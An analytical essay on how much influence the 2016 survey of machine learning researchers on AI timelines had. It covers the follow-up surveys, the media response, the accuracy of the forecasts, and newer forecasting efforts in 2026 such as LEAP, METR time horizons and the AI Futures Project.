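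Testing the paper's influence directly would take an experiment, such as showing the paper to one of two random groups and then asking both for their AI timelines. Nobody appears to have done this, so the evidence is indirect. The best of it comes from researchers who visibly built on the 2016 survey.

### Surveys that reused the questions

Three years later, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran the first follow-up, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences, mostly in the autumn of 2019. They received 524 responses (20%) and used 296 of them for the forecasts. In aggregate, these respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

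That is almost the same date as in 2016, but for an easier target. In 2019 researchers estimated when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, rather than every task better and more cheaply. Zhang and colleagues also combined the answers differently. They took the median of each of the two parameters that define a respondent's curve, instead of averaging everyone's probabilities, partly because outliers affect the result less. This method changes the 2016 result from 2061 to 2058. An easier target should have produced an earlier date, so either researchers had become a little more cautious or they paid little attention to the definition.

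Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 of the 2016 respondents and matched the old and new answers of 49. For these people, they repeated the original definition of HLMI and the mistaken 40-year interval. The group's forecast for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change was not statistically significant. The 2016 respondents were probably more likely than other researchers to have read the paper. If reading it had moved their opinions closer to its forecast, their answers should have stayed close to 2061.

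AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2022 and 2023. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the 2023 edition as a rerun of the earlier two, with almost all the questions identical. Grace and colleagues published both sets of results in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025, two years after the 2023 survey closed.

| Survey | Respondents | What machines must do | Year of 50% chance |
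|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 (in the forecasts) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid human | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | As in 2016 | 2047 |

The 2023 survey was larger because AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. The wider pool probably doesn't explain the earlier date, since researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest. But the answers still depended heavily on how the question was worded. Of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023, those who gave dates for set probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away.

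AI Impacts has also published results from a 2024 survey on its website, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle is "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so expectations seem to have moved earlier again. On the same page, AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because the 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents.

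### How much of this was influence on other people?

The repeated surveys show that the 2016 questionnaire shaped what researchers asked over the next eight years. But much of this was the original team continuing its own work. Of the 2017 paper's five authors, Zhang and Dafoe worked on the 2019 survey, and Grace and Salvatier worked on the later ones. They brought in new colleagues, and several thousand researchers answered their questions, so the influence extended beyond the five. Still, the repeated surveys are weaker evidence of influence than adoption by an unconnected group would have been.

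The 2016 survey also provided a baseline for measuring changes in opinion. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which draws on the same 2019 survey, reports that 68% of researchers wanted the field to give AI safety more priority, up from 47% in 2016. The comparison is rough because the 2019 questionnaire described AI safety broadly, as work on making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A researcher with no interest in catastrophic risks could easily support such work. Even if the rise was real, the paper may not have caused it.

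Citations are weaker evidence than reuse, because researchers often cite a survey for one sentence of background. Zhang and colleagues called the 2017 paper "highly-cited" in 2022, but more recent work can quote a newer survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, uses the 2023 survey's date of 2047. It also warns that expert surveys give very different results when the wording changes, citing the question about full automation as an example. Grace and colleagues first reported that gap in the 2017 paper. Among people who study forecasting, the warning may have stayed influential longer than the 45-year estimate.

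Use in policy documents also needs careful interpretation. Grace's website lists a 2023 British government paper under the 2022 survey, so that paper is not clear evidence that the 2016 survey reached officials. Officials may also quote a forecast without changing any decision because of it.

In the *FAQ* for AI Impacts, Grace makes a modest case that the surveys are useful to policymakers. She writes that people had often assumed nobody working in AI worried about human extinction, and that the answers disproved this. She thinks the forecasts should be "treated as rough estimates" and that they often justify closer analysis more than action on the exact numbers. If the 2016 survey changed minds, it may have done so through its 5% figure for an extremely bad outcome rather than its predicted dates. But news coverage in 2017 generally treated 5% as low, which is hard to reconcile with that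 explanation.

### The case against a large effect

Researchers were already debating AI timelines before 2017. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys on when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest published in 1972, and AI Impacts had collected about 1,300 public predictions by 2018. Müller and Bostrom had asked experts many of the same questions in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They used the term "high-level machine intelligence", asked about its risks, and found that the median expert gave it an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050. Grace and colleagues modeled their survey on this one, so some of what later researchers borrowed from the 2017 paper came from Müller and Bostrom.

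The paper offered a larger and better-defined sample of machine learning researchers, as well as forecasts for specific tasks. It may also have made later forecasts seem normal. According to Zhang and colleagues, most aggregate forecasts in existing surveys fell between 2035 and 2050, but since 2016 most had fallen between 2040 and 2070. But the surveys used different definitions, and a stricter definition would produce later dates even if no one had changed their mind.

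Researchers' forecasts hardly changed in the years after the paper appeared. The date by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts' first report on the 2022 results, gave a preliminary date of 2059 and described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, though six of those eight years were just the time between the surveys.

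The date then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Grace and colleagues note that ChatGPT was launched during that time and that two widely publicised open letters warned about AI. The survey data are not enough to determine which of these events mattered, but new AI systems seem a much likelier cause than a paper from 2017. The stable answers before 2022 are a little ambiguous, since a well-known estimate could have influenced later ones. If so, that influence was weak enough to be overcome within about a year.

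The paper also made little impression on the nine prominent people in the field who named the year's most important AI story for Axios' *The biggest AI stories of 2017*. None of them chose the survey. Andrew Ng and Andrew Moore chose Libratus, a program that had beaten professional poker players. Geoffrey Hinton listed three technical advances. Rodney Brooks picked a television advertisement in which the NFL promoted its use of machine learning, because it showed how far the hype had spread. Even Azeem Azhar, who chose work on the responsible use of AI, named a talk on prejudice in algorithms and a paper on fairness.

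Nine people are too few to settle the question, and most of them build AI systems, so they would naturally think of technical results. People who write about the long-term future might have answered differently. Still, Axios introduced the answers by saying that AI had moved to the centre of public conversation that year, with some people warning of superintelligence and others calling the fears exaggerated. None of the nine mentioned the survey, although it was directly relevant to that argument.

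Later editions also attracted attention, which makes it harder to credit the first with making the series well known. Pillay's (2024) profile of Grace for TIME focused on the 2023 survey, which also drew sharper criticism. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam who had taken part and regretted it, objected that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers consider the risk a concern. By then the dispute was about what such surveys should ask, and the 2016 questionnaire had helped set the pattern for them.

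### Influence and accuracy are different things

The paper's forecasting record is weak evidence of its influence, because a forecast can change a debate even if it is wrong, and people may not notice an accurate one. The record does affect how much weight the paper's numbers deserve now.

One event can't prove a 50% forecast right or wrong. If forecasters are well calibrated, about half of the events should happen before their 50% dates and half after. If nearly all of them happen early, the forecast dates were too late.

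At least two of the task forecasts were too slow. Respondents gave AI an even chance of being able, by 2026, to write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades, but chatbots could do this by 2023. The error on mathematics was much larger. The 2016 forecast put proving theorems good enough for a top journal decades away, but in 2026 AI systems did far more than that. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, although formal validation could take several years. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

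These two examples are not a fair sample, because essays and proofs are written work, which language models do especially well. The forecasts of 2027 for truck driving, a physical job, and 2049 for writing a *New York Times* bestseller are not yet due. Zhang and colleagues' respondents forecast a bestseller by 2034. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers by their own method, they got 2059, ten years later than the original forecast solely because of the change in method.

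Researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 often expected slower progress than those surveyed in 2016, giving later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared. This is weaker evidence against the 2016 forecasts than it seems, because AI Impacts kept every old task in the questionnaire, whether or not AI could already do it, and its curve-fitting method only allows future dates. The history essay task therefore received a future date in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT came out. Some of the apparent delay probably comes from respondents who didn't know what existing systems could do, or who read the task descriptions very strictly.

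Forecasts in newer surveys were also too slow. According to Todd, the median researcher in the 2024 edition did not expect AI to solve an unsolved maths problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054, which now looks about 28 years too late. Todd also compared other forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. AI experts had done better than superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, but both groups had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. He included his own mistakes, such as giving a 7% chance that AI would solve such a maths problem by December 2027.

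Nobody can yet judge the accuracy of the forecast for HLMI itself. The 2016 aggregate gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so its failure to arrive by then was the likely outcome. If HLMI arrives in the next few years, the 2061 date will look far too late, although the forecast gave only an even chance by that date and allowed some chance of a much earlier arrival.

### What people rely on in 2026

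Expert surveys are still part of the discussion, but their design has changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) follows experts, superforecasters and members of the public for three years, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Many of the panel's questions concern measurable results within a year or two, so researchers can soon check who was right. Many of the task forecasts in the 2016 survey also fell within ten years, but its main questions concerned events that respondents placed decades away, and it collected each person's answers only once.

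Like Grace and colleagues, LEAP has found wide disagreement among experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI at least about an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter put the chance at about 30% or less. The median expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". The institute later revised its published description of one result after readers pointed out that it misdescribed what the question measured.

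The debate now relies more on measurements of AI systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, estimates "time horizons", the length of tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Most LEAP forecasters expected the time horizon at an 80% success rate to be three hours by the end of 2026. According to Todd, AI reached that level in April. Time horizons measure current ability, so using them to forecast a date still requires assumptions about whether the trend will continue and whether success on test tasks carries over to ordinary work.

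In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combined several such measurements in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This means roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

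Lifland and colleagues' biggest source was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, they had given that outcome less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive forecast. They then extrapolated from research ability, employees' reports of their own productivity and the share of tasks that Anthropic had automated. None of the methods in their summary uses a survey of when researchers expect human-level AI.

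Grace and colleagues had already asked about the idea behind their forecast in 2016, when they surveyed experts on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI does most research and so speeds up its own improvement. Only 29% of respondents thought the argument was more likely than not to be broadly correct, and half thought it unlikely. In 2026, people debating timelines have returned to that question with data on how much research AI already does.

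The influence of METR's report is also documented. Lifland and colleagues revised their dates and named the report as the main reason. Eight days later, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions from other people who were rethinking their timelines because of it, and from many sceptics. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that, according to experts, superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. There is no comparable record of people revising their forecasts because of the 2017 paper. Fewer people published detailed timelines then, so some may have changed their minds without saying so.
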